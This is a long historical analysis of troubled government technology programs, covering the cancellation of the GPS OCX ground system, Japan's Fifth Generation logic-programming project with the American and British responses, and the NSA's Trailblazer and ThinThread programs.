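The Space Force formally accepted Blocks 1 and 2 in July 2025, nine years late. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) notes that acceptance required the program office to process multiple waivers. OCX still could not correct satellite clock drift well enough to guarantee accurate time, a basic job of a GPS ground system, so the old system was going to steer the clocks during the next tests.

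Until then Raytheon had led the testing, much of it in the factory. Government testers now tried OCX with real satellites, ground antennas and user equipment. Thomas Ainsworth, the acting head of space acquisition, told Congress on March 25 that the testers had found extensive problems "across all sub-systems" and that many remained unresolved (Ainsworth, 2026, *FY27 Space Budget Hearing*). The defects affected functions such as constellation management, cybersecurity and the handling of M-code, an encrypted military signal that is harder to jam. Colonel Stephen Hobbs, who commanded the unit that runs GPS, said the defects would have put existing military and civilian services at risk.

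RTX maintained that it had delivered a "mission-capable system." But Ainsworth told lawmakers that both the government and the contractor had made systems engineering mistakes, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Eyes Canceling ‘Troubled’ GPS Ground System*. The government also accepted software with known faults.

In the fall of 2025 the Space Force compared the work left on OCX with the work needed to make AEP meet the same requirements. It judged the OCX schedule much riskier, and the Pentagon's acquisition chief canceled the program on April 17, 2026. Officials had seen no practical substitute for OCX in 2016, but ten years of stopgap upgrades to the old system had since produced one.

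### What OCX cost

The U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026) puts the program's total cost at about $6.27 billion as of January 2026, including all of Raytheon's funding and the government's own testing and support costs. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) gives a higher figure of more than $7 billion.

Neither agency explains the gap, but inflation may account for much of it. GAO's annual assessment uses 2025 dollars, which make earlier spending look larger, while the Space Force does not mention any adjustment. The assessment puts software at $3.19 billion, or 41.27% of the total, which implies a total of about $7.7 billion. GAO also reports that the program had spent over 90% of its money, which would be about $7 billion or more.

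Higher figures in the press, such as the $7.6 billion in Bloomberg Government's *More Problems Found in RTX’s GPS Satellite Control System* (2026), are probably estimates of the whole program's cost rather than money already spent. Even the Space Force's figure is about 70% above the $3.7 billion originally expected.

### Upgrading the old system

AEP can already control GPS III satellites and provide a basic version of M-code. After the 2016 review, the Air Force improved AEP's defenses against cyberattack, and DOT&E thought AEP might have become more secure than the first version of OCX would be. In April 2026, Lockheed received another $105 million to upgrade AEP. By comparison, the Space Force had planned to request about $332 million for OCX in the 2027 budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system, citing ‘insurmountable’ challenges*, though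 the Lockheed contract may not cover everything AEP needs.

The last of the ten GPS III satellites launched on April 21, four days after the cancellation. The Space Force told the trade publication Defense Daily that it was still using OCX for launches and checkout, as Via Satellite (2026) reported. But GAO warned that satellites already in orbit could not fully use some of their most advanced features:

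- **L5**, a civilian signal meant for uses such as aviation where safety depends on it. A receiver that combines it with the older civilian signal can correct for delays in the upper atmosphere. AEP needs more upgrades before it can fully support L5 on GPS III. In 2019 the Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Center treated the ground system's ability to command and monitor the new civilian signals as part of making them operational.
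- **Full M-code.** AEP offers the core of this signal, but OCX was going to provide all of its functions. Finishing OCX would not have been enough, because the military may need up to a million new receivers, according to Breaking Defense (2026). SatNews' *GAO Report Finds Full Deployment of Secure Military GPS Receivers Delayed* (2026) gives 2049 or later for completing that job.

The next satellites, GPS IIIF, could be delayed too. Lockheed says they will resist jamming eight times as well as their predecessors. The first are due in fiscal 2027, but Space Force officials told GAO that the ground system would not be ready for them until 2028 or 2029, whichever option they chose.

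The Space Force now wants to combine maintenance of the ground system with continuous development. It plans to award a five-year contract for this in mid-2028, according to DefenseScoop's *Space Systems Command eyes mid-2028 for GPS sustainment upgrade contract* (2026). It also plans a fourth generation of GPS, built in increments, with the ground system ready before the satellites launch, according to an article excerpted in RNTF's *OCX Replacement, Reviving R-GPS* (2026).

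### Comparing GPS and OCX

| | GPS | OCX |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 1973–1995 | 2010–2026 |
| Planned completion | About 1984 | 2016 |
| Cost | Roughly $5–12 billion | $6.27 billion to over $7 billion |
| Main products | Satellites and receivers | Software |
| Contracting | Separate contractors for satellites and ground equipment | One prime contractor, cost-plus |
| Alternative | Transit, too slow for aircraft | AEP, which kept improving |

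GPS and OCX both ran about ten years late, so delay alone can't explain why only GPS succeeded. GPS became useful long before it was finished. Four satellites were enough to test the idea, and 16 were enough to help an army cross the Iraqi desert. Apart from Block 0, OCX could offer users nothing until it was reliable enough to take over control of the whole constellation. OCX also had to outperform a working system that improved each time OCX was delayed, whereas GPS had no serious competitor.

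The Air Force successfully upgraded AEP, which is also software, during the years when OCX was failing. This is evidence against the idea that the service could manage hardware but not software. AEP is a closer comparison to OCX than the original GPS is, and its record favors small steps over a single large replacement. The comparison is not a clean test, however, because the two systems had different contractors, and the AEP upgrades were less ambitious and have yet to provide everything planned for OCX.

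Two programs decades apart can't establish that the government has become less competent. There is some evidence of a decline. Parkinson ran the GPS office for its first five years, for example, whereas the 2015 review of OCX cited high staff turnover. But OCX had a harder job in some ways. In 1978 hardly anyone depended on GPS, so engineers could make mistakes in orbit and learn from them. By 2025 a botched handover could have disrupted aircraft, banks and phone networks around the world, so the Space Force had to be much surer that the software worked before switching over.

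## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American and British responses, 1982 to 1993

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. The project is probably the closest historical precedent for a state directing AI research, because the ministry picked a technical approach, paid for the work and set up a central institute to do it. The United States and Britain responded with their own AI programs. None of the three programs built the intelligent machines its planners had hoped for, though all three produced useful research.

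### What MITI wanted to build

MITI announced the project at a conference in October 1981, alongside national projects in supercomputing and robotics, according to *Introduction to the fifth generation*. Engineers counted four earlier generations of computers, each built from better electronic parts. MITI wanted the fifth to differ in what it could do, with machines that could store large amounts of knowledge, draw conclusions from it, and work out what their users wanted.

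The ministry also wanted to change Japan's reputation. The American AI pioneer John McCarthy wrote in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) that many people, including many Japanese, thought the country relied too much on imported science. MITI chose logic programming, which came mostly from Europe. Hewitt (2009), in *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems*, suggests that MITI saw this approach as a way to leapfrog the American computer industry instead of copying it.

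There were also technical reasons for choosing logic programming. Robert Kowalski, one of its founders, wrote in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation* that it was useful for AI, databases and software specification, and that it seemed well suited to computers with many processors working in parallel. Most computers at the time had a single processor, and MITI's planners correctly expected that to change.

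But AI researchers disagreed about whether logic was the right foundation. Most Americans in the field used a different language, Lisp, and some rejected the logic-based approach entirely. In an influential 1971 thesis, Terry Winograd of MIT wrote that "our heads don't contain neat sets of logical axioms" and argued that people rely on many procedures and rules of thumb (quoted in Kowalski 2014, *History of Logic Programming*).

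### How a logic program answers a query

An ordinary program lists the steps that the computer should take. In a logic program, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer finds the steps. The best-known logic language is Prolog, which Alain Colmerauer's group in Marseille created in 1972 after working with Kowalski. Here is a small program, adapted from one of Kowalski's examples:

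```
mother(john, mary).
father(john, paul).
mother(paul, ruth).

grandmother(X, Y) :- mother(X, Z), mother(Z, Y).
grandmother(X, Y) :- father(X, Z), mother(Z, Y).
```

The first line means that John's mother is Mary. Capital letters stand for unknowns and ":-" means "if", so under the first rule, Y is X's grandmother if Y is the mother of X's mother. The second rule covers the father's side. To find John's grandmother, a user types `grandmother(john, Who)`, and the computer works backwards from the question:

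1. It tries the first rule, which requires John's mother. It finds Mary.
2. It looks for Mary's mother and finds nothing.
3. It goes back, forgets Mary and tries the second rule, which requires John's father. It finds Paul.
4. It looks for Paul's mother, finds Ruth, and gives Ruth as the answer.

Going back to try another route is called backtracking. The same program can answer the reverse question of whose grandmother Ruth is, without new code.

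The two rules do not depend on each other, so a machine with two processors could try both at once. With thousands of rules and hundreds of processors, this might save a great deal of time. Engineers measure the speed of such machines in logical inferences per second, or lips. One inference is roughly one successful match between a goal and a rule or fact, so finding Ruth takes five inferences.

### ICOT and its machines

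MITI gave the work to a new research center in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT). According to Michard (1992), ICOT started with about 40 researchers and had about 200 by 1992, including some foreign visitors. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the total investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

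Japanese computer manufacturers lent ICOT most of its staff, usually for three years. Researchers in Japan rarely changed employers, and Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, judged a temporary institute to be an effective way around that problem. But people left just as they had become experts. David Warren, who had written the first Prolog compiler and ran a logic programming group at Bristol, reviewed the project for ICOT in 1992. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, he counted this turnover as a handicap, along with ICOT's inability to choose most of its own staff.

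The project had three stages:

- **Initial stage, 1982 to 1984.** ICOT developed the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI), a single-user computer with hardware designed to run logic programs.
- **Intermediate stage, 1985 to 1988.** Researchers moved from one processor to many, and began writing an operating system for parallel machines.
- **Final stage, 1989 to 1992.** The manufacturers built five versions of the Parallel Inference Machine (PIM), and ICOT finished the operating system, PIMOS, and wrote applications.

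ICOT changed languages during the project. Backtracking is awkward on a parallel machine, because when one processor abandons a guess, every other processor that has used the guess must undo its work too. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) describes how the computer scientist Ehud Shapiro, while visiting ICOT, developed a version of logic programming without backtracking. ICOT based its own language, KL1, on the same idea. A KL1 program picks a rule and never returns to the others. If it picked the first grandmother rule, it would never find Ruth unless the programmer had written the search by hand.

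So the project lost much of what had made logic programming attractive. Warren thought KL1 was too low-level for most users and too high-level to be the machine's basic language. Keith Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, replied that when ICOT made the decision, no other logic language could both run efficiently on many processors and support an operating system. Clark, who had helped invent this family of languages, accepted that by 1992 there were better starting points.

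ICOT's finished machines passed their target of 100 million logical inferences per second (lips), as Warren confirmed, and *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993) gives a measured speed of 150 million. The best Prolog systems of 1982 managed about 40,000 lips, so the increase was between 2,500 and 3,750 times, though an inference in KL1, ICOT's language, does slightly less work than one in Prolog.

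### How ordinary computers caught up

The PSI machines were obsolete before the project ended. Clark noted that new Prolog compilers on $5,000 workstations delivered comparable performance, and the workstations also ran the other software people depended on. Warren thought that ordinary commercial machines with several processors might also come close to the PIM's performance if someone ported ICOT's software to them.

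RISC (reduced instruction set computer) chips, a new kind of microprocessor that ran a small set of simple instructions very quickly, had made the difference. Their makers sold them in large numbers and could afford to improve them every year, while ICOT's partners built only a few machines of each design. If a special-purpose computer starts out ten times as fast as a commercial one and commercial chips get 50% faster each year, the lead is gone in just under six years. American companies that made special computers for Lisp collapsed in the late 1980s for much the same reason.

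Evan Tick wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that one could criticize ICOT for naively trying to leapfrog these chips. Tick thought that building the PIMs gave Japanese companies some experience in designing processors, but that they could presumably have got it from a more conventional project.

Other approaches to AI overtook logic programming more slowly. A logic program has only the knowledge that people put into it, and writing down everything a useful system needs to know, including all the exceptions, took an enormous amount of work. Neural networks and statistical methods learn from examples instead. Researchers published an influential method for training neural networks in 1986, and by the end of the decade statistical systems were the best at recognizing speech. Even so, an expert in 1992 could not have known that neural networks would come to dominate AI, which happened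 only after 2012, when researchers had far more data and computing power.

### Did the project fail?

The New York Times reported in June 1992 that the project was "fizzling to a close", having missed many of its ambitious goals and failed to produce technology that Japan's computer industry wanted (the article is reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). The government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Edward Feigenbaum and Howard Shrobe add that the applications were only demonstrations, and that manufacturers became disenchanted because the project used a programming language outside the mainstream and gave them little that their customers could use. Feigenbaum's opinion carries some weight because he had co-written a popular 1983 book warning Americans about the Japanese challenge.

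Most of the experts ICOT asked to review its work in 1992 disagreed with the press. Warren called the project a considerable success and compared building a machine and operating system entirely on one kind of logic language to climbing Everest or putting a man on the moon. Hervé Gallaire, in *Report on FGCS Project*, considered the project's scientific success beyond dispute. Wolfgang Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, put the economic impact at "probably close to zero" but thought this was the wrong test for basic research, whose benefits might come much later.

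These reviewers were not neutral. Gallaire had run a similar laboratory in Europe, and Clark credited the project for his professorship. Shapiro (1992), another reviewer, compared the review workshop to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present. He described the "Logic Programming Mafia" rising one after another to praise the project and ask for ICOT to continue. *The Fifth Generation Project* (Shapiro, Warren and colleagues, 1993), a retrospective published in Communications of the ACM in March 1993, has a similar limitation because its nine contributors included ICOT's research director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, other ICOT researchers, and Kowalski, who recalled being "delighted" that the project had focused on logic programming.

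The allies' criticisms are more informative than their praise. Shapiro accepted that ICOT had reached its technological goals, but thought its applications had shown that the approach was practical, not that it was better than the alternatives. He thought this was partly because the people who wrote the applications were not the people who needed them. Clark and Warren both wanted ICOT's work compared with conventional machines, which nobody had yet done.

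Part of the trouble was the target, 100 million logical inferences per second, which measured speed rather than usefulness. That speed mattered only to people who had already decided to use logic programs. ICOT met this main numerical requirement at about the planned time, but it did much worse at producing a result worth having before something better arrived.

The best defense of the project is that it trained people. Tick, who worked at ICOT in 1987 and 1988, described engineers from rival companies working together, using email, publishing abroad and earning doctorates at an unusually high rate. Several later left their employers for other companies or universities, which surprised some of the companies. The Times article estimated that the project had trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science. Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya also thought the project's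 most important benefit was the spread of knowledge, though they doubted that the project could be a model for later ones. Tick was unsure whether Japan needed a national project on this scale to create networks among engineers, and proposed a permanent research institute that would not have to produce advanced machines by a deadline.

### Why the VLSI project did better

MITI had good reason to think it could organize research. From 1976 to 1980 it had run a project on very large-scale integration (VLSI), which means putting huge numbers of transistors on one chip. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba took part. The project cost about ¥70 billion, of which the government paid around ¥30 billion. In the 1980s Japanese companies came to dominate the world market for memory chips, and many people gave the VLSI project some of the credit.

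It isn't clear how much credit the VLSI project deserved for Japanese companies catching up, since they were investing heavily on their own and might have caught up anyway. VLSI was also an easier project than the Fifth Generation in several ways.

The VLSI companies knew they wanted memory chips that stored four times as much, and customers were waiting to buy them, whereas nobody knew exactly what the Fifth Generation's knowledge processing computer was for. The VLSI companies also had different skills to pool. Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya thought this might have mattered less at ICOT, which makes sense if hardly any company had much experience of logic programming.

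The VLSI project also tried several approaches to its hardest problem, printing finer circuits. Separate groups in its joint laboratory worked on different machines that drew patterns with electron beams, and the project also supported Japanese camera companies developing optical printers. The optical method became the industry standard. If MITI had backed only electron beams, it might have produced impressive equipment that chip factories did not want.

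### Strategic Computing in the United States

The Fifth Generation announcement alarmed Western governments, which tended to credit MITI's research schemes for Japan's success in computers and chips (Ray, 1993). American companies formed a joint research venture, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, in Austin, Texas. In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, started the Strategic Computing program in response. It spent about $1 billion in ten years, more than twice as much as the Fifth Generation project.

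DARPA's program managers funded work at universities and companies instead of setting up a central institute. The work covered chips, parallel computers, speech, vision and expert systems (programs that imitate a specialist's judgment using a large set of rules). DARPA promised three military applications, both to give the research direction and to persuade Congress to pay for it. These were a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

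The vehicle fell far short of the program's plans. By 1987 it could follow a road in Colorado at up to about 20 kilometers an hour, but its vision software handled shadows and changes in light poorly, and it was far from ready for a battlefield. DARPA soon dropped it. The agency's enthusiasm for AI was fading, and its managers moved more of the money into fast parallel computers for scientific work.

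Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002), concludes that DARPA's program never achieved machine intelligence. DARPA had expected advances in chips to lead to better computers, which would run better AI, which would make the military applications possible. But the parts of the program progressed at different speeds, and its managers could not connect them.

Still, some of the parts did well by themselves. DARPA's money helped Carnegie Mellon University build Sphinx, a speech recognizer that could handle about 1,000 words from speakers it had not been trained on. Sphinx used statistics learned from recordings, an approach that dominated speech recognition for the next two decades. Carnegie Mellon also developed a self-driving van with DARPA's support, and in 1989 a student there, Dean Pomerleau, trained a small neural network to steer it using examples of human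 driving. Neither system relied on the handwritten rules that had been central to DARPA's plans in 1983.

### Alvey in Britain

Britain's Alvey programme ran from 1984 to 1990 and was named after John Alvey, the engineer who chaired the committee behind it. The government provided £200 million of its budget of about £350 million, and industry provided the rest. The money paid for joint projects between companies and universities in chip making, software engineering, knowledge-based systems, and ways for people to communicate with computers. The programme was meant to strengthen a struggling industry, a more modest aim than Japan's goal of building a new kind of computer.

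Clark thought Alvey and ESPRIT, a similar European program, almost certainly would not have started without the Fifth Generation project, or would have had much less money. Treleaven argued in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that the project's main effect outside Japan was on how governments organized research. Before these programs, British companies and universities had little contact with each other. Afterward, joint research on technology not yet close to market became the usual European model.

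Alvey's evaluators found that the programme was good at getting people to work together and improved British research. It did not make the British computer industry competitive. Fujitsu bought most of ICL, the country's largest computer maker, in 1990, the year the programme ended.

| | Fifth Generation | Strategic Computing | Alvey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main period | 1982–1992 | 1983–1993 | 1984–1990 |
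| Budget | ¥54 billion ($417 million) | About $1 billion | About £350 million, including industry's share |
| Organization | One central institute | Grants and contracts | Joint company and university projects |
| Technical approach | Logic programming | Several, with an early emphasis on expert systems | Several |
| Lasting benefits | Trained researchers, parallel logic languages | Speech recognition, parallel computing, self-driving research | Links between companies and universities |

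### The risk of choosing an approach too early

A national research program with a single approach can find it especially hard to abandon a wrong idea, because each decision makes the earlier ones harder to reverse. Once ICOT had chosen logic programming, it made sense to design hardware for it. That hardware needed a new operating system, and then applications that ran only on that system. By 1988, switching to ordinary workstations would have meant throwing away most of six years' work.

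ICOT had tried to keep the program flexible. According to its *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, it planned each stage in detail only at the end of the one before, and its budget was supposed to depend on results. Warren nevertheless found the program inflexible, with its length, milestones and hardware fixed in advance. Both accounts could be right, because ICOT changed programming languages between stages but never reconsidered its decision to base everything on logic programming.

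The special hardware also cut ICOT off from outsiders who might have told it that something was wrong, because they could not easily try software that ran only on machines hardly anyone owned. Shapiro reported that everyone at the 1992 workshop seemed to agree that this had reduced the project's impact. A two-year follow-on project then moved KL1 to ordinary computers, but by then most potential users had lost interest.

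A government can gain by trying several approaches before committing to one. Suppose a ministry has $400 million and four candidate approaches, and its favorite has a 40% chance of being the right one. If it commits all the money to the favorite now, it can expect to spend $160 million on the right approach. If it first spends $80 million trying all four, and this raises its chance of choosing correctly to 70%, it can expect to spend 70% of the remaining $320 million, or $224 million, on the right one. The trials are worth their cost if they raise the chance above 50%.

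Early trials can mislead. In 1982 neural networks would probably have lost any fair contest, because computers were too slow and data too scarce. A ministry that ran such a contest and funded only the winner would have made the same kind of mistake as MITI, a few years later. It would have been safer to reserve some money for small groups with unpopular ideas, much as Los Alamos kept a few people working on implosion until the gun design failed for plutonium.

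The case for commitment is that a laboratory that changes direction every year will not finish anything. Clark suspected that most other countries would have given up within the ten years, and Shapiro credited the project's leaders with a coherent vision that generated real enthusiasm. The Times article argued instead that Japan's ability to stay the course, usually a strength, had become a liability once the computer industry moved in another direction.

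The American and British programs test this argument, because they backed several approaches and still fell well short of machine intelligence. MITI would probably have missed its most ambitious goals whatever approach it had chosen, since the computers of the 1980s were far too weak. But DARPA could drop its vehicle project and move the money elsewhere without abandoning its work on speech, whereas ICOT's languages, machines and applications all depended on the same approach.

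## The NSA's Trailblazer program and in-house intelligence computing, 1999 to 2011

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, builds and buys computers for its own analysts, whereas ICOT's machines had few obvious users. For decades the NSA did this very well. In 1950 a company founded by former Navy codebreakers delivered Atlas to the Navy's codebreakers, whose work the NSA took over in 1952. Atlas was one of the first American computers to store its own program. In 1962 IBM delivered Harvest, which it had designed with the agency to search huge volumes of text, and the NSA ran it for 14 years. Companies built the hardware, but the agency's mathematicians and engineers knew what to ask for and could tell whether they had got it.

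The NSA was weaker at managing itself. The Department of Defense Inspector General carried out the first comprehensive inspection of the agency in 1991 and found that nobody had centrally planned its growth and that its internal oversight was inadequate. During the 1990s its staff shrank by about a third and it hired few young engineers, while the people it spied on were moving to fiber-optic cables, mobile phones and email. At a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence hearing, published as *Nomination of Lieutenant General Michael V. Hayden* (2006), Senator Barbara Mikulski described the NSA of 1999 as "an analog agency in a digital world". In January 2000 the agency's headquarters computers failed for about three days, leaving it unable to process intercepts.

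Michael Hayden, an Air Force general who became NSA director in March 1999, turned to private companies. In 2001 the agency handed much of its office computing and telephone network to a group of contractors. Trailblazer, which Hayden launched in late 1999, applied the same policy to the agency's central work of finding useful intelligence. A former insider told The Washington Spectator that the NSA's own staff had previously developed its most advanced tools.

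### More than 1,000 priorities

The fullest public account of Trailblazer is the Baltimore Sun article *System error* (Gorman, 2006). It draws on interviews with 25 intelligence professionals, 13 of whom had worked on the program or overseen it. Most of them spoke anonymously.

The NSA was then taking in about two million pieces of data an hour. It used crude signs, such as keywords or a message's origin, to decide what to keep, and threw away about 95% of the data without converting it into readable form. Trailblazer was supposed to turn everything into text or speech, look for patterns and connections between people, store the results in a searchable database, and send the important items to the right analysts.

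The first plan contained more than 1,000 priority items, and the list grew. Managers elsewhere in the agency rushed to have their own programs redefined as part of Trailblazer because they expected it to be safe from budget cuts. The program passed through three divisions: a Transformation Office that closed after a year, the Signals Intelligence Directorate, and the Information Technology Directorate. Each time, the new leaders changed the design. According to Gorman's sources, nobody ever defined a standard data format, which the system needed to sort material from different places.

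Even people inside the program had trouble saying what it was. NSA's *TRAILBLAZER* (2004), an internal newsletter article by a newly assigned staff member, collects Hayden's descriptions of it. In January 2000 it was "the prototype of our future", and by September 2003 it was one of several programs in a "system-of-systems". The article calls the complexity "daunting" and notes that official documents described Trailblazer as both an acquisition program and a transformation program. An acquisition program needs a testable requirement, and it is hard to write one for transforming an agency.

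The main contract went to Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), which was also building a troubled case-management system for the FBI. Hayden (2002), in *TRAILBLAZER Announces Award of Technology Demonstration Platform (TDP) Contract*, told staff that the company would first work on the hardest problems "in a limited environment before scaling to the entire mission". The plan was sensible, but people familiar with the work told Gorman that SAIC assigned too few employees with the necessary skills and did not refuse unrealistic demands from the NSA. The NSA official in charge, William Black, had worked for SAIC between two periods at the agency. He insisted on making all key decisions but had too many other duties to follow the program closely.

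Trailblazer was due to begin operating in fiscal 2009, nine years after it started, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's 2004 audit, *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems*. By the end of 2004 it had not passed Milestone B, the review before detailed engineering. The NSA postponed the review because of technical problems with SAIC's demonstration platform, and an advisory panel then recommended setting a new baseline.

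### What it cost and delivered

The usual figure for Trailblazer's cost, $1.2 billion, is an estimate from Gorman's anonymous sources, and the government has never published a total. The insider who spoke to The Washington Spectator said spending averaged $400 million a year, which would reach $1.2 billion in three years. Hayden told Congress in April 2005 that the program was "a couple to several hundred million" dollars over budget. Without a public baseline, outsiders cannot calculate the overrun as a percentage.

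Keith Alexander, who replaced Hayden in August 2005, at first planned to rework Trailblazer, but canceled it in 2006. Gorman's sources said it had by then produced little more than isolated tools and a set of diagrams that covered most of a wall. The NSA disputed such descriptions. Another newsletter article, NSA's *Something You Can Put Your Hands On* (2004), lists a database of knowledge about targets, a viewer for network data, and several rapid prototypes. A spokeswoman said in United Press International's *NSA Intel System Over Budget* that intelligence agencies and the military had used several Trailblazer products successfully since the September 11 attacks. Some parts were probably useful, but the program never delivered the integrated system that had justified it.

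### ThinThread

Another group at the NSA had already built a small system for the same problem, called ThinThread. Bill Binney, Ed Loomis and Kirk Wiebe had a working prototype by 1999. Diane Roark, who worked for the House Intelligence Committee, helped them get about $3 million to develop it.

ThinThread sorted data at the collection site, whereas most of the NSA's systems sent it to headquarters first. In Mayer's *The Secret Sharer* (2011), Binney says ThinThread charted relationships among people and discarded useless material in real time. It relied mainly on metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when, rather than on content. If a foreign suspect communicated with an American, the software was supposed to encrypt that traffic and set it aside until analysts had legal authority to look further.

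Suppose ten million messages pass through a site in a day, and one in a thousand has some link to a suspect. ThinThread would send those 10,000 messages to headquarters, while a centralized system would have to transmit and store all ten million. But if ThinThread wrongly flagged one irrelevant message in a hundred, it would add about 100,000 false alarms. It could also discard a message that seemed irrelevant but turned out to matter a year later.

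Hayden rejected the prototype partly because of false alarms. In a memoir quoted by the Cato Institute, he writes that the NSA tried it at a listening station in Washington State, where it took months to train on a single target and did little better than a person. The agency's best technical people thought parts of it were elegant but that "it just wouldn't scale", and its lawyers thought it would be illegal. Hayden also admits that when the NSA asked companies for things nobody had done before, they were at best not much better or faster than the agency itself, which undercuts much of the case for outsourcing.

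ThinThread's developers reject these objections, and an independent test gives each side some support. The NSA had reportedly ended development in August 2001, but its testers evaluated the system for possible deployment in March 2002. They found that development with the pilot site was going smoothly and identified no technical obstacle. They also found almost no documentation, no program plan, and no agreed criteria for success. One person maintained the web interface and changed it when users telephoned or emailed. The project lacked the kind of configuration control NASA had relied on for Apollo. The testers thought most of these faults could be fixed, partly by assigning more people. A small team had built a system that worked at one site, but turning it into a service for the whole agency would have taken much more work.

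### What the inspectors found

The NSA's own inspector general examined Trailblazer's early contracts and blamed "inadequate management and oversight". Investigators found no record of the program's specific priorities and could not trace all the spending. The contracts set no limit on labor costs, and the NSA had overpaid some contractor employees. Gorman dates the inspector general's report to 2003, but it seems to be the one that the Pentagon's auditors date to September 2004.

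The Pentagon's audit, prompted by a complaint that Binney, Loomis, Wiebe and Roark filed in September 2002, went further and compared ThinThread with Trailblazer. The auditors concluded that the NSA was using resources inefficiently and might be developing a "less capable" long-term system that would take longer and cost significantly more, according to POGO's *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste*. A less censored version of the audit, quoted in Eddington's *Why is Mattis Declaring War on Whistleblowers?* (2017), describes ThinThread as "a less costly and more capable solution" that was ready for deployment. The auditors also cited an outside study ordered by the House Intelligence Committee. In July 2001, more than a year before SAIC won its Trailblazer contract, that study had described the program as poorly executed.

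Hayden disagreed with much of this. The NSA rejected two of the audit's six recommendations and accepted the other four only in part. The agency responded that the world's most advanced cryptologic experts had assessed the situation and were confident in its decisions, and that the draft report left out important information. It also argued that Trailblazer was meant to change the agency's culture as well as its software, and had already delivered significant capabilities.

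Eddington, a Cato Institute analyst who sued for the audit's release and openly sides with ThinThread's developers, overstates its findings when he writes that it validated all their core allegations. When the NSA objected to a statement that Trailblazer had wasted money, the auditors replied that they were only describing the complaint. The government has also blacked out the spending figures, most of the technical comparison and many of the recommendations. Readers can see the auditors' judgment that ThinThread was cheaper and more capable, but not the measurements behind it.

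Some of the most dramatic claims have even less public support. ThinThread's developers and Roark say that it could have prevented the September 11 attacks. Thomas Drake, an NSA executive, says that a later run of the software on the agency's stored data found signs of the plot that other systems had missed, and that managers buried the results. These claims come from people who had backed ThinThread and lost the argument over it.

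### Secrecy and correction

Many of the people the auditors interviewed asked for anonymity because they feared, with some reason, reprisals from managers. According to the Cato Institute, Hayden warned the workforce in an April 2000 message that employees who took their own proposals to Congress would face his anger. In July 2007 the FBI raided the homes of ThinThread's developers and Roark while investigating leaks to the press.

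Drake had given the auditors documents and later contacted a reporter. In April 2010 prosecutors charged Drake with ten crimes, including violations of the Espionage Act, a 1917 law best known for its use against spies, according to the New Yorker article reprinted by Common Dreams (2011). POGO, a group that investigates government waste, reports that most of the Espionage Act charges concerned documents connected with the audit. In June 2011 prosecutors dropped the felony charges, and Drake pleaded guilty to the misdemeanor of exceeding the authorized use of a computer.

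The government released the audit to POGO that same month, six and a half years after the auditors finished it and about five years after Trailblazer's cancellation. It withheld about 100 paragraphs, according to Eddington, many of them apparently unclassified. A 1959 law lets the NSA withhold information about its activities whether or not it is classified.

Congress exercised some oversight despite the program's secrecy. In 2003 it required the NSA to get the Pentagon's permission before signing large contracts. But only a few congressional staff members understood the program, and the GAO never examined it because nobody in Congress had asked. Former Senator Bob Graham, who had chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Gorman that most members lacked the background to understand the agency well.

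Openness does not guarantee quick correction either. The GAO publicly criticized OCX in 2015, and the Pentagon kept it going for another 11 years, while Trailblazer lasted only six or seven years from launch to cancellation. Secrecy did clearer harm by preventing outside engineers from examining the design or suggesting alternatives, and by making it harder for other agencies to learn from the failure.

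### Turbulence and Accumulo

Alexander wanted "smaller steps, more rapidly done", and replaced Trailblazer with Turbulence, a collection of smaller programs. The Center for Public Integrity puts Turbulence's budget at $500 million and reports that it, too, suffered delays, overruns and technical problems. *Hard sell* (Washington Technology, 2007) quotes Senate Armed Services Committee staff, who wrote in March 2007 that Turbulence had the same management deficiencies that had troubled the NSA since at least the end of the Cold War. Splitting the work into smaller programs also split the budget, which made it harder for lawmakers to track the whole effort's progress. But Turbulence was only about 18 months old when the article appeared, and documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden in 2013 show that parts of it later went into wide use.

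The NSA also went back to writing some of its own software. In 2008 its engineers began building Accumulo, a database that spreads very large amounts of information across many ordinary computers. They based it on a design that Google had published two years earlier and added a security label to every entry. If an entry has the label "secret and counterterrorism", the database returns it only to users with both permissions. Analysts with different clearances can therefore search the same database, whereas the agency might otherwise need a separate one for each group. Accumulo solved part of the problem that Trailblazer had tried to solve all at once. In 2011 the NSA gave the code to the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that manages free software, so anyone could use or improve it.

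### In-house or just smaller?

ThinThread is weak evidence that in-house teams do better than contractors, because it was also far smaller than Trailblazer. Its prototype cost about $3 million, roughly 1/400 of Trailblazer's estimated cost, and never had to serve the whole agency. Accumulo was also small and built in-house, and the public knows about it because the NSA chose to release it. Any in-house projects that failed in the same years may still be secret.

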